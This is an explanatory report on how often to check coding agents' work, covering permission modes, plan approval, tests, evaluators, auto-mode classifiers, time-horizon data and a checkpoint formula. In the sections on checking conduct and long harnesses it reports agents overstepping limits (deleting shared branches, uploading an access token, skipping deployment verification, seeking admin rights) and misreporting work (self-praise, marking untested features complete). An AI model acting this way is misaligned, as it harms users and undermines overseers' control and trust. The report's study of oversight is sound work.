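# Checking an AI agent's work step by step or delegating large tasks whole: reliability and productivity

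## What is being compared, and how it is measured

A coding agent is an AI system that reads a code base, edits files, runs commands and acts on the results with little or no human input between steps. Whoever gives the agent work chooses how much it does before a person or a program checks the result. A developer can ask for one function and read it before asking for the next, or paste in a bug report and come back later to changes in a dozen files. Frequent checks catch mistakes early but take up the developer's attention. Checking less often means fewer interruptions, but the agent can build more work on a mistake before it is caught, and the developer has more to read at the end.

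Most of the evidence on this choice comes from programming, where work is unusually easy to inspect. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents in several kinds of environment, gives three reasons: version control shows exactly which lines changed, tests serve as a partial specification that a machine can run, and a team can often reverse a failed change. The review adds that checking is incomplete even in software.

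### One run of a coding agent

*Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) defines a coding agent as a large language model, the kind of system that powers chatbots, running in a loop with access to tools, toward a given goal. The harness, which is the software around the model, runs the loop. It sends the model the task description and a record of everything so far. The model's reply may contain a tool call, which is a structured request to open a file, change some lines or run a command. The harness carries out the request, though it may first require the user's permission for a sensitive tool. It then adds the output to the record and sends the longer record back. The loop stops when a reply marks the task as complete, but this doesn't verify the work, because the reply comes from the same model that did it.

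Given an instruction such as "add this feature and make the tests pass", the agent finds the relevant files, plans a change, edits and retests the code until it compiles and the tests pass, and reports back. It may deliver edited files on the developer's machine, a commit (a recorded set of changes), or a pull request (changes proposed for review before they join the shared code base).

*Sharp Tools* (Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues, 2025) describes a short run with Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. A developer pasted in a bug report from GitHub, the code-hosting site. The agent searched the code base, described the problem and attempted a fix; after another prompt, it wrote a test and ran it. The developer had to read through the edits to find that one of them, among others that were plausible, wrongly altered a function call. The developer rejected that edit and went on to the remaining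 five.

### Task size, check frequency and who checks

Delegation size is the amount of work an agent does between one check and the next. In one-shot delegation, the largest size, the developer hands over the whole task and checks the finished result. In incremental delegation, the developer hands over the task in subtasks and checks each before the next begins. Incremental delegation covers a range of sizes, since a task can be split into three subtasks or thirty, and a harness that stops for approval at every command makes the steps smaller still.

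People often confuse three things: how large a task the developer assigns, how often the work is checked, and who or what checks it. The verifier may be a person, a test suite, a formal tool that proves properties of code, or another AI model. In this report, delegation size means the amount of work the agent does between two checks by a given verifier, or between two human checks if no verifier is named. Suppose an agent works for four hours on one assignment while a test suite runs every minute and a person reads the result once. The delegation size is one minute of work with respect to the tests and four hours with respect to the person. If the developer assigns the same task in one message but approves every edit by hand, the delegation size with respect to the person is a single edit, even though the assignment is still four hours long.

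Experiments on agents can vary one of these factors and hold the others fixed. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) keeps the assignment fixed and changes when the check happens. In one arrangement, the agent makes several complete attempts and a verifier picks one. In the other, the agent proposes several next actions at selected points and the verifier picks which to execute. Ideally, the agent uses the verifier only at critical steps, meaning those where the expected gain from checking justifies the extra sampling and verification. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) varies the verifier. Under one set of instructions, a lead agent does the complete final verification itself, starting from a clean build. Under another, the lead writes the whole solution alone and then launches sub-agents, each with a different assignment to find faults in it.

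Studies with people rarely separate these three factors cleanly. A developer who splits a task gives the agent smaller assignments, checks its work more often, and has more chances to give it missing information. If splitting the task gives better results, any of these could be the reason.

A checkpoint is a point at which a person or program checks the work and its state is saved, so that the developer can return to it if a later check fails. The per-step error rate, written ε, is the probability that an agent's next step is wrong, given that all earlier steps were right. With ε = 0.02, an agent that has made no errors so far has a 2% chance of getting the next step wrong.

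### What counts as a better result

Studies define task success differently. Benchmarks usually count a task as solved when automatic tests pass. Kumar and colleagues asked participants whether they were satisfied enough with a fix to submit it as a pull request. The agent's own report of completion is a weaker measure than either. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that assignments that appear complete can contain mistakes that take people substantial work to correct.

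The number of errors that escape the check depends on both the agent and the verifier. A false acceptance is wrong work that the verifier accepts, and a false rejection is correct work that it rejects. If 20 of 100 changes are wrong, and the verifier accepts a quarter of the wrong ones and rejects a tenth of the correct ones, it accepts 72 correct changes and 5 wrong ones, so about 6.5% of the accepted work is faulty. With the same verifier, an agent that made fewer errors would lower that percentage. Some escaped errors are regressions, in which something that worked before the change fails after it.

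Human minutes are the time people spend writing instructions, answering questions, and checking and repairing the work. Review time is the part spent on checking, which includes understanding the work, finding faults and arranging repairs. Review already took up a large share of developers' time before agents. Robbes and colleagues cite an observational study in which developers using Copilot, a code-completion tool, spent 22% of their time evaluating suggestions and 14% writing new code. Two equally correct changes can take different amounts of time to review, so *Software Delegation Contracts* (2026) measures the reviewability of an agent's work separately from its correctness.

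Elapsed time runs from the request to the accepted result, including all waiting. Computing cost used to be small enough to ignore next to a programmer's salary, but this is no longer true everywhere. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's report on its own use of agents, puts the median researcher's agent use at $2,400 a day in October 2026, at list prices. The last measure is finished software delivered, meaning working features that reach users. It is the hardest outcome to measure and the one that most people care about. Lines of code and pull requests are easier to count, but both can rise while delivery stays flat.

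These measures can give conflicting results for the same piece of work. In an invented example, a developer wants an agent to replace the payment library in an online shop, and the agent makes an early mistake in how it rounds prices. If the developer splits the work into eight subtasks, the agent takes ten minutes on each and the developer takes six minutes to check it. The developer catches the mistake in the second check, and the agent repeats that subtask. If the developer delegates the whole task at once, the agent runs for 90 minutes and the developer finds the mistake in a 25-minute review. By then other code depends on it, so the agent takes an hour to make the repair and the developer takes another ten minutes to check it.

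| | Eight subtasks | One-shot |
|---|---:|---:|
| Agent minutes | 90 | 150 |
| Human minutes | 54 | 35 |
| Elapsed minutes, developer at the desk | 144 | 185 |
| Elapsed minutes, each check waits 15 minutes for the developer | 279 | 215 |

With the developer at the desk, the incremental version finishes 41 minutes sooner but takes 19 more minutes of the developer's time. If the developer is in and out of meetings, the one-shot version finishes first. When the developer responds promptly and the chance of a mistake is *p*, the expected elapsed time is 128 + 16*p* minutes for the incremental version, with its eight subtasks, and 115 + 70*p* minutes for the one-shot version. The one-shot version is therefore faster on average when *p* is below about 24%. These results depend on the rather generous assumption that one review of everything is as likely to find the rounding mistake as a short review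 of the part that contains it.

### Why small steps, and why the question is open again

The preference for small steps is older than AI agents. Iterative development, which spread widely with the agile movement of the early 2000s, has teams build and try out software in short cycles, because a wrong assumption is harder to fix once a whole system depends on it. The case for small code reviews is similar. A reviewer can keep fifty changed lines in mind, and if something breaks there are few places to look.

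Early AI tools fitted this habit because they completed a line or a block at a time. Robbes and colleagues cite one study in which developers with clear goals preferred small suggestions they could check quickly, while developers without a plan, for instance when using an unfamiliar library, preferred larger ones as a starting point. Agents fit the habit less well. Robbes and colleagues estimate that 22% to 29% of 128,018 GitHub projects had adopted coding agents by February 2026, and find that commits made with agents are larger than commits by people alone. Developers also run several agents at once. At OpenAI, two thirds of researchers had four or more running at peak times, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026). Checking each of those agents every ten minutes would leave little time for other work.

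The larger change is in how long a task an agent can finish. The usual measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, with length measured by the time a skilled human needs. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, times human experts on a set of tasks, runs the models on the same tasks, and fits a logistic curve to the results. If *q* is the probability of success and *t* the human time, the curve is log(*q*/(1 − *q*)) = *a* − *b* log *t*, and the 50% horizon is the *t* at which the right-hand side is zero.

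*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure. It put the 50% horizon of models such as OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) used a larger task suite and put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which relays METR's data file as of October 2026, lists a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 60.6 hours. The model's horizon at 80% success is about 70 minutes.

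That interval is one reason not to base delegation size on the headline number. In March 2026, METR (2026) reported that correcting a modelling mistake had lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* states that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that task suite. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous re-analysis (ErnestScribbler, 2026), finds that the doubling time changes by less than 10% under every variation tried. The horizons themselves are less certain, because a systematic error in the human timings as large as the spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

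Even an exact horizon would be a limited guide to delegation. It measures the difficulty of a task, not how long an agent works unattended; METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The human timings come from skilled contractors new to the material, so a "two-hour task" is one that takes two hours for a new hire, not for the person who wrote the code. A 50% horizon describes average success across tasks, not the odds on each one. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR also does not count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task. A large job that splits into independent pieces is many small tasks, and a developer can check it piece by piece. The long tasks that METR has in mind are more like debugging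 a complex system, where each fix reveals problems that make sense only in light of the earlier attempts.

METR's tasks also have clear success criteria that a program can score, which much real work lacks. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), partly addresses this gap. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks and found models weaker at judgment than at coding. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

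Figures from real assignments are lower than the benchmark suggests, but they are rising fast. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed without help 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. The company cautioned that changes in which tasks researchers chose to delegate may explain part of the gain. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam reads the company data as an 80% horizon of about nine minutes at Google and, after an upward adjustment for ambiguous tasks and tool errors, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Benchmark-based estimates are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. Some of that gap exists because the human times come from people who work at different speeds. Naam says an expert in a field may be up to ten times faster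 than the people METR timed. Even a tenfold difference would leave a factor of three or four, which the messiness of real work could plausibly explain.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Difficulty for the AI systems was nearly flat for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes and close to linear elsewhere. If the same pattern held for parts of a larger task, cutting a five-hour assignment into half-hour parts would raise the agent's chance of success on each part considerably, and cutting those into three-minute parts would add little. But METR's short tasks are separate tasks, not parts of its long ones, and the parts of a divided assignment also have to work together.

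## Checking practices for coding agents, from approving each action to reviewing one large change

Developers check coding agents in roughly six ways, and most combine several of them. An invented job makes the practices easier to compare. A charity wants its membership website to import records from CSV files, which are spreadsheets saved as plain text. The work divides into eight subtasks:

1. a page for uploading the file
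2. a parser that turns the file into rows
3. matching of the file's columns to fields in the database
4. validation of each row
5. detection of people who are already members
6. writing the new records to the database
7. a report of rejected rows
8. a background job for large files

The charity's offices write the day before the month. The agent doesn't have this information, so its parser reads the month first and switches to day-first only when that fails, as it does for 25/12/1990. A birth date of 03/04/1990 becomes 4 March instead of 3 April, and no error message appears because 4 March is a real date. The parser gets 132 of the year's 365 dates wrong, those whose day number is 12 or less and differs from the month number. Because the site recognises existing members by name and birth date, a member with a swapped date gets a second record.

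### Approving every action

In Manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's documentation. The developer sees each command or edit before it takes effect, so rejecting a harmful one leaves nothing to roll back. Omissions are harder to notice because they don't trigger an approval request. A single edit also doesn't show how the parts of the code fit together. In the import job, the date mistake appears in one line of one edit, and the developer catches it only if they think of the offices' date format at that moment.

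The practice takes a lot of attention. If the import takes 100 actions and the developer spends 20 seconds on each, approvals take more than half an hour, and the agent waits every time. Many people stop reading the prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably for harmless commands, but paid testers in Anthropic's own experiment caught only 13.6% of clearly dangerous ones. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off. Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing manual approval as the default, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works poorly.

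### Approving a plan before work starts

In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads the code, runs exploratory commands and writes a plan. In most sessions, Claude Code blocks edits to the source until the developer approves the plan. The developer can rewrite the plan in a text editor or send it back. When approving the plan, the developer also chooses whether to review each edit or let the agent continue on its own.

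A plan shows what the agent intends to do. For the import, it might show that the agent means to overwrite existing members when the charity wants to skip them, or that it has left out the report of rejected rows. Correcting either mistake takes one sentence, because no code exists yet. The plan shows the date mistake only if it goes into that much detail. Even a good plan doesn't show errors the agent makes later while carrying it out.

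Too much detail in a plan can also cause errors. In a harness Anthropic described in 2026, one agent writes the plan and another builds from it. Anthropic told the planning agent to stick to product goals and high-level design, because a wrong technical detail in the plan would carry over into everything built on it.

Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, which suggests they read plans more carefully. A developer can also reject a sound plan after thinking of something better, so the 39% isn't an error rate.

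### Subtasks that end in tests, a saved version and a review

Here the developer asks for one subtask, runs the tests, reads the changes and saves them as a commit before asking for the next. *Pomona* (Williams, Evripiotis and colleagues, 2026) describes a fixed version of this procedure at Bloomberg, the financial-data company. Pomona is a set of instructions for an agent that makes small improvements to code quality. The agent takes the top item from a backlog file, makes the change, and runs the project's tests and its linter, a program that flags suspicious or untidy code. It then deletes the finished item, adds any follow-up work to the backlog, commits the change and opens a pull request that an engineer must approve. The agent has instructions to split any change that grows too large, and the team later added an automatic check that enforces a size limit.

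In the import job, the developer can run the new parser on a real file from one of the offices and check a few birthdays. The developer then finds the mistake before any other code depends on the parser, so the agent has to redo only one commit.

Problems that arise between subtasks are harder to see this way. Suppose the duplicate check reloads the whole membership list for every row. It works on a test file of 20 rows, and nobody notices the problem until the background job receives 50,000. The developer also has to decide where to divide the work and return eight times to check it. Some of those checks achieve little, such as reviewing an upload page before any code reads the file.

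Commits make rollback simple. Claude Code also has what Anthropic's documentation calls checkpointing. The harness saves the state of the code before each user prompt, and the developer can rewind to any of these checkpoints, even if nobody checked the work at that point. A developer who delegates the import as eight subtasks, with one prompt for each, therefore gets eight checkpoints, while a single prompt for the whole import gives only one, saved before the agent starts, however long it works.

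Rewinding also leaves some changes in place. Anthropic says it doesn't undo most edits by sub-agents, and it doesn't undo a shell command's changes to a file unless Claude's editing tools had also modified that file in the main conversation. One of Claude Code's looser settings automatically approves file edits and commands that delete or move files in the working directory, so an agent can delete a file without asking and the rewind function may be unable to restore it. Anthropic advises developers to keep using Git, the usual version-control system, which can restore the file if someone had committed it.

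### Automatic checks inside the harness

Tests, linters and type checkers can run without a person present, so the harness can run them after every edit and return any failures to the agent to fix. They take computing time, and good tests take effort to write.

Automated checks catch only the kinds of errors they were written to catch. A type checker flags text passed to a function that expects a date, but it misses a date with the day and month swapped, because the value is still a date. If the agent wrongly assumes that 03/04 means 4 March, any tests it writes are likely to contain the same assumption and pass. A test built from a real file, with known birthdays from the charity as the expected answers, fails on its first run, and the agent can correct the parser before the developer hears about the error. The two tests may look almost identical in the code.

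A second AI model can check things that are hard to write as tests. Anthropic found that agents asked to evaluate their own work tended to praise it even when plainly mediocre, and that making a separate evaluator sceptical was much easier than making an agent critical of itself. AI Engineer's *Claude for long-horizon tasks* (2026), an account of an Anthropic talk, describes the resulting loop, in which an agent in one context builds, an agent in another judges the proposal against a goal or a scoring guide, and the work goes back and forth until it passes.

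The evaluator in Anthropic's harness opens the running application in a browser and clicks through it as a user would, which exposes faults that are hard to see in the code. At first, it found real problems but classed them as minor and approved the work. After several rounds of changes to its instructions, it still missed small layout problems and bugs in deeply nested features. An evaluator like this would find the charity's date mistake only if someone had written down the date format.

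### One review of a large finished change

The developer can also hand over the whole import and come back to a pull request of perhaps 1,500 changed lines. This is the first practice in which a person sees all the parts together. The developer can try the feature on a large file and find the slow duplicate check, or notice that the validation and duplicate-detection code compare names in different ways. But the developer may miss the one line that sets the date order among so many changes.

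Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, watched eight people supervise agents and found a pattern they call Confirmation–Diagnosis–Correction–Redo. The user checks the result, looks for the step that went wrong, corrects it, and has the agent redo the work. Participants mostly looked for the faulty step by reading the history from the beginning. When users check only at the end, they may have to search the whole run and have the agent redo all of it, and seven of the eight were dissatisfied with checking this way. Being able to take over at any time didn't solve the problem, because six said it left them unsure when to check. The agents did tasks such as booking travel and converting invoices, which participants followed through screenshots and activity logs. Finding the faulty step should be easier in software, because a programmer has a list of changed lines and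 a test suite.

Until the pull request is merged into the shared code base, rollback is easy, but it discards everything, including the subtasks that were right. Once people have used the feature, restoring the old code isn't enough. If the offices import 10,000 members whose birthdays are spread evenly over the year, about 3,600 birth dates in the database are wrong, and removing the parser doesn't correct them.

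The reviewer's capacity limits this practice as much as the agent's does. A developer blogging at slhck.info (2026) writes that the newest agents work for far longer than seemed likely a year earlier. The developer still won't give an entire project to one session, because the model and the person can each keep track of only so much context.

### Extra checks only before risky actions

Claude Code's auto mode, now the default for terminal sessions, requires the user's approval for few actions. The harness first applies any rules the user has set, then approves reading and most edits inside the working directory. It sends nearly everything else to a classifier, a second model that judges whether an action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it. The classifier blocks production deployments, mass deletions in cloud storage, transfers of sensitive data to outside services, and merges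 of pull requests that no person has approved. When it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness goes back to requesting the user's approval. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a mode called Auto-review.

The classifier sees only the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the project's instruction file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the company removed the agent's own explanations so that the agent couldn't persuade the classifier to approve an action, and removed tool outputs because a file or web page might contain hostile instructions. As a result, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up a job number or made it up. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that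 the user had authorised it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't agreed to a force-push, which overwrites history on the shared server.

Users can set limits in conversation, such as telling the agent not to push until they have reviewed the work, and the classifier will enforce them. But the classifier rereads these limits from the conversation at each check, so a limit can be lost when the harness shortens a long conversation and drops the message that contained it. A rule in the settings file can't be lost this way.

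In the import job, the classifier would stop the agent from changing the structure of the production database. It would do nothing about the dates, because the parser is an ordinary file in the working directory and edits to such files bypass the classifier. Anthropic exempts these edits because people can review them later through version control, but that helps only if someone does review them. By default, the agent can also push to the project's main branch without asking, so a developer who wants to review the changes first has to add a rule.

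Each check adds a short delay and uses some compute, mostly for shell commands and network operations, and the developer is free to do other work. The actions the classifier is meant to stop often cannot be undone, so a miss can do permanent damage.

### Checking the result and checking the conduct

A reviewer can check the result, meaning whether the finished change does what it should, and the conduct, meaning what the agent did along the way. Suppose the agent gets the dates right and the import passes every test, but the agent tried it out by loading a real membership file into the production database. When one row failed, it posted the file to a public code-sharing site to debug it. The pull request shows neither action, and undoing the change wouldn't remove the test records or make the members' details private again.

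Agents have done comparable things. Anthropic keeps an internal log of such incidents, in which agents deleted branches on a shared server after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to a computing cluster, and tried to change the structure of a production database. The company says the model was overeager and took initiative that the user hadn't intended. In another incident, a deployment command failed a preliminary check and the agent retried with an option that skips verification. Someone who checked only whether the deployment worked would have had no reason to look for the skipped verification.

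A result can pass a test even when the agent has done more than the user asked. Anthropic describes an agent that was asked to set up read-only access to billing data and tried to assign a role with full administrative control. That role would also have let the user read the data, so a test for read access would have passed. The classifier compared the action with the user's request and blocked it.

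Tests and final reviews check the result, while action-by-action approval and classifiers check what the agent does along the way. A developer can also read the log of commands afterwards and may find a leaked password in time to change it, though not in time to prevent the leak. An agent can take only permitted actions and still produce a wrong result, as the one that swapped the charity's dates did.

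### How harnesses keep long runs checkable

A long run can also fill the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. The harness then has to summarise the earlier work or start a new session, which has no memory of the previous one. *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, a summary of Anthropic's early work on this problem, lists several failures. Agents tried to build everything at once and ran out of context halfway, leaving broken code with no notes. Agents in later sessions saw that a lot had been built and declared the project finished. Agents also marked features as complete without testing them from end to end.

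The original post, Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long running agents* (November 2025), proposes an initializer agent that runs once to prepare the project for all the sessions that follow. According to an account of a later talk by Anthropic staff, published by AI Engineer (2026), this agent leaves a feature list, a progress file, a Git repository and a script that starts the application. Each feature has a flag that records whether it passes its tests. Another summary, Seven Mental's *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, says that the list can have more than 200 entries and that the agents doing the work may change only the flags, so they can't rewrite a requirement they have failed to meet.

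In each later session, the agent reads the progress file and the Git history, starts the application and tests that it still works. It then picks one feature that doesn't yet pass, builds it, tests it, commits it and updates the progress file. The session should end with code that is fit to merge into the main branch.

For the charity, the list might require that a file containing 03/04/1990 produce a birth date of 3 April 1990, and that importing the same file twice create no duplicate records. Because these entries exist before the parser does, the agent can't base them on its own code. But if the initializer gets the date format wrong, the list and the parser will contain the same mistake, and every check against the list will pass. The developer can prevent that by reading the list before the run starts. The developer comes back hours later to one commit per feature and can restore any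 of them. The developer has still delegated the whole task at once, but the tests have checked the work feature by feature.

Other developers use much the same design. Osmani's *Long-running Agents* describes a version with a plan file, progress notes and a rules file. Each round starts afresh from what is on disk, and Osmani says a developer can build this setup in an evening. According to a post on CSDN, a Chinese programming site, OpenAI also recommends keeping execution plans and decision logs in the code repository for Codex.

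Anthropic's 2026 harness made the intermediate checks stricter. The building agent worked in sprints of one feature each. Before each sprint, it and the evaluator agreed in writing on what would count as done, with 27 criteria for one part of a game-making program. If the evaluator graded the work below the threshold on any standard, the sprint failed and the builder received detailed feedback. Anthropic compared the harness with a single agent given the same one-sentence request. The single agent's program looked finished, but the game's characters didn't respond to the controls. The harness produced a playable game at more than 20 times the cost. This was one pair of runs, judged by the engineer who had built the harness, and the harness had also expanded the request into a plan with 16 features, so it is impossible to say how much of the improvement came from the frequent checks.

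Anthropic later dropped the sprints. With a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, the builder worked for more than two hours on a music-production program without dividing the job, and the evaluator checked only after the builder had finished. The run took about four hours and cost $124. The evaluator still found serious gaps. Users couldn't drag clips along the timeline, and after a round of repairs the record button switched on and off without recording any sound. Because both the model and the timing of the checks had changed, the run doesn't show that late checking is as good as early checking. Anthropic concludes that an evaluator is worth its cost when a task is beyond what the current model does reliably alone. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* adds that a harness encodes assumptions about what a model can't do, which go out of date as models improve.

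## What mathematical models say about how often to check

Suppose a job consists of *n* steps, each building on the one before, and the agent gets each step wrong with probability ε. If a single wrong step spoils the job, the chance that the job comes out right is (1 − ε)^*n*. With ε = 0.02, that is 82% for 10 steps, 36% for 50 and 13% for 100. To have a 90% chance of completing a 100-step job correctly, an agent would need an ε of about 0.001.

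An error counts here only if the agent doesn't fix it. A coding agent that runs tests and fixes the errors they reveal therefore has a lower ε than one that doesn't, even if both make the same number of errors while working.

The formula shows how quickly unchecked errors compound, but it can't determine how often to check because it leaves out the resources each check takes. It also assumes the same error rate at every step, an assumption several researchers have tested against METR's data.

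### Is the error rate constant?

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that each agent has a half-life. If the agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, measured in human working time, its chance of completing a task of *t* minutes is 2^(−*t*/*h*), where the half-life *h* is the agent's 50% horizon. Doubling the length of a task then squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Ord's explanation was that long tasks consist of many subtasks, any of which can fail independently and ruin the whole. If so, an hour's work has the same chance of success whether it is counted as one task or as twelve five-minute ones.

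If an agent's success rate has a half-life *h*, its 50% horizon is *h* and its 80% horizon is *h* × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 0.32*h*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered within the noise. But *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% ones, whereas a half-life implies about three times. The gap was much wider for Claude Opus 4.5, which had horizons of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80% on METR's original task suite, according to the announcement reproduced in the LessWrong thread *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*. With a half-life of 4 hours 49 minutes, the 80% horizon would be 93 minutes.

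One model's gap isn't decisive. The 95% interval for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours, and at the bottom of that range a half-life would predict an 80% horizon of 35 minutes, not far from the estimated 27. Noise in the human timings also widens the gap. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), METR expects it to push 80% horizons down and the most capable models' 50% horizons up. One correction would cut those 50% horizons by about 30%, although METR can't rule out anything from no cut to 60%. A 30% cut would raise the ratio of Opus 4.5's 80% horizon to its 50% horizon from 0.09 to 0.13, still well short of the 0.32 that a half-life predicts. The larger suite in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) doesn't remove the timing problem, because METR measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated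 the rest.

Hamilton (2026) refitted the data with a Weibull curve, exp(−(*t*/*s*)^κ), which allows the failure rate to change as a task goes on. The rate is constant when κ = 1, falls when κ is smaller, and rises when κ is larger. Hamilton found κ below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for humans. Ord accepted this in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and withdrew the half-life hypothesis. A κ of 0.6 would put Opus 4.5's 80% horizon at about 44 minutes, closer to the measured 27. The Weibull curve fits about as well as METR's logistic curve, but their predictions for easy tasks differ widely. Ord notes that the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon a twentieth as long as METR's curve does. The data barely constrain this horizon, which is the one that matters to someone who wants to delegate work without checking it.

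### What uneven tasks do to the curve

A falling curve of this kind doesn't show that agents become more reliable as they work. It would also appear if half of all tasks were easy, with a constant 5% chance of failure in each hour, and half were hard, with a constant 60% chance.

| Task length | Easy tasks completed | Hard tasks completed | All tasks completed | Apparent failure rate in the last hour |
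|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 hour | 95% | 40% | 67.5% | 32.5% |
| 2 hours | 90% | 16% | 53% | 21% |
| 3 hours | 86% | 6% | 46% | 13% |

The apparent failure rate drops by more than half, only because the successes at three hours come almost entirely from easy tasks. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper. METR's tasks do seem to be uneven in this way. A commenter in the LessWrong thread notes that Opus 4.5 solved about a quarter of the two-to-four-hour tasks, which were mostly cybersecurity, and about half of the 4-to-16-hour tasks.

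Moss, in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), built a statistical model in which tasks of equal length differ in difficulty. In this model, the 80% horizon changes by about a factor of ten depending on whether it is calculated for a typical task of a given length or averaged over all tasks of that length. A statistician who works with METR agreed in the comments that averaging over all tasks, including hard ones, was the right approach. The average is also the safer guide for a developer who can't tell beforehand how hard a task will be for the agent.

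Repeated attempts at the same task can help distinguish the two explanations. In the invented example, two attempts at a one-hour task both succeed 53% of the time (the average of 0.95² and 0.40²), which equals the success rate on two-hour tasks. These rates are equal for any mixture of constant failure rates, as long as the mixture is the same at every task length. Two successes at one hour would be rarer than one success at two hours if failure rates fell during each task, and more common if they rose.

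Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, developed this test and applied it to METR's records of individual runs. Zhao found no model for which the data clearly favoured a falling rate. In the older data release, the results for all five frontier models pointed towards a rising rate, as expected if errors compound within a task. In the newer release, the results for three of five frontier models did too, based on pairs of runs launched at different times. When Zhao kept only tasks with measured human times, this was true of none of ten models. The test depends on a two-hour task behaving like a one-hour task that continues for another hour, which nobody can verify with METR's data because no task in it comes in two lengths. The rate could appear to rise just because difficulty for the agent grows faster than human time does.

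A constant ε is still a reasonable starting point for a single task, but using the same ε for all tasks is not. In the example, if the agent gets through the first hour, the probability that the task is easy rises from 50% to 70%, so the developer can check less often afterwards. If the agent fails in the first hour, there is a 92% chance that the task is hard.

### The checkpoint law

*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zelin Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026; not the Ruiqi Zhao who analysed METR's runs) derives a formula for the best checking interval. In the model, the agent takes *k* steps, then a perfect verifier checks that segment. If the segment contains any error, the harness discards all of it and the agent restarts from the last checkpoint. Each check counts as *c* agent steps.

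The derivation takes four lines:

- An *n*-step job has *n*/*k* segments.
- Each attempt at a segment costs *k* + *c*.
- An attempt is free of errors with probability (1 − ε)^*k*.
- The agent therefore needs (1 − ε)^(−*k*) attempts per segment on average.

Multiplying these together gives the expected cost of the job:

*T*(*k*) = (*n*/*k*) × (*k* + *c*) × (1 − ε)^(−*k*)

With 16 steps, an error rate of 0.049 and a check that costs as much as four steps, the formula gives the following.

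| Steps between checks | Checks if nothing fails | Expected attempts per segment | Expected total cost |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 16 | 1.05 | 84 |
| 2 | 8 | 1.11 | 53 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.22 | 39 |
| 8 | 2 | 1.49 | 36 |
| 16 | 1 | 2.23 | 45 |

The work itself makes up 16 of the total, and the rest is checking and rework. At *k* = 1, the agent seldom repeats anything, but checks make up most of the total. At *k* = 16, the agent has to do the whole job more than twice on average. Any interval from 4 to 16 gives a total within about 25% of the lowest, so a developer who has only a rough idea of ε doesn't lose much.

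Setting the derivative of *T* to zero gives *k*(*k* + *c*) = *c*/β, where β = −ln(1 − ε), which is nearly equal to ε when ε is small. The solution is

*k** = ½(√(*c*² + 4*c*/β) − *c*)

and this approaches √(*c*/ε) when checks are cheap and errors rare. The square root goes back to J. W. Young's rule for how often a long computation should save its state. In the example above, the exact answer is 7.1 steps, while the square root alone gives 9.

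Because of the square root, the best interval grows much more slowly than reliability. Cutting ε tenfold, from 0.049 to 0.0049, lengthens the interval from 7.1 steps to 26.6. Doubling an agent's half-life lengthens it by roughly 40%. METR estimates that 50% time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023. If that continues and the error rate halves each time, the best interval would double about every 262 days, provided a check takes as much work as before. This slower growth is another reason not to use a model's time horizon as a checking interval.

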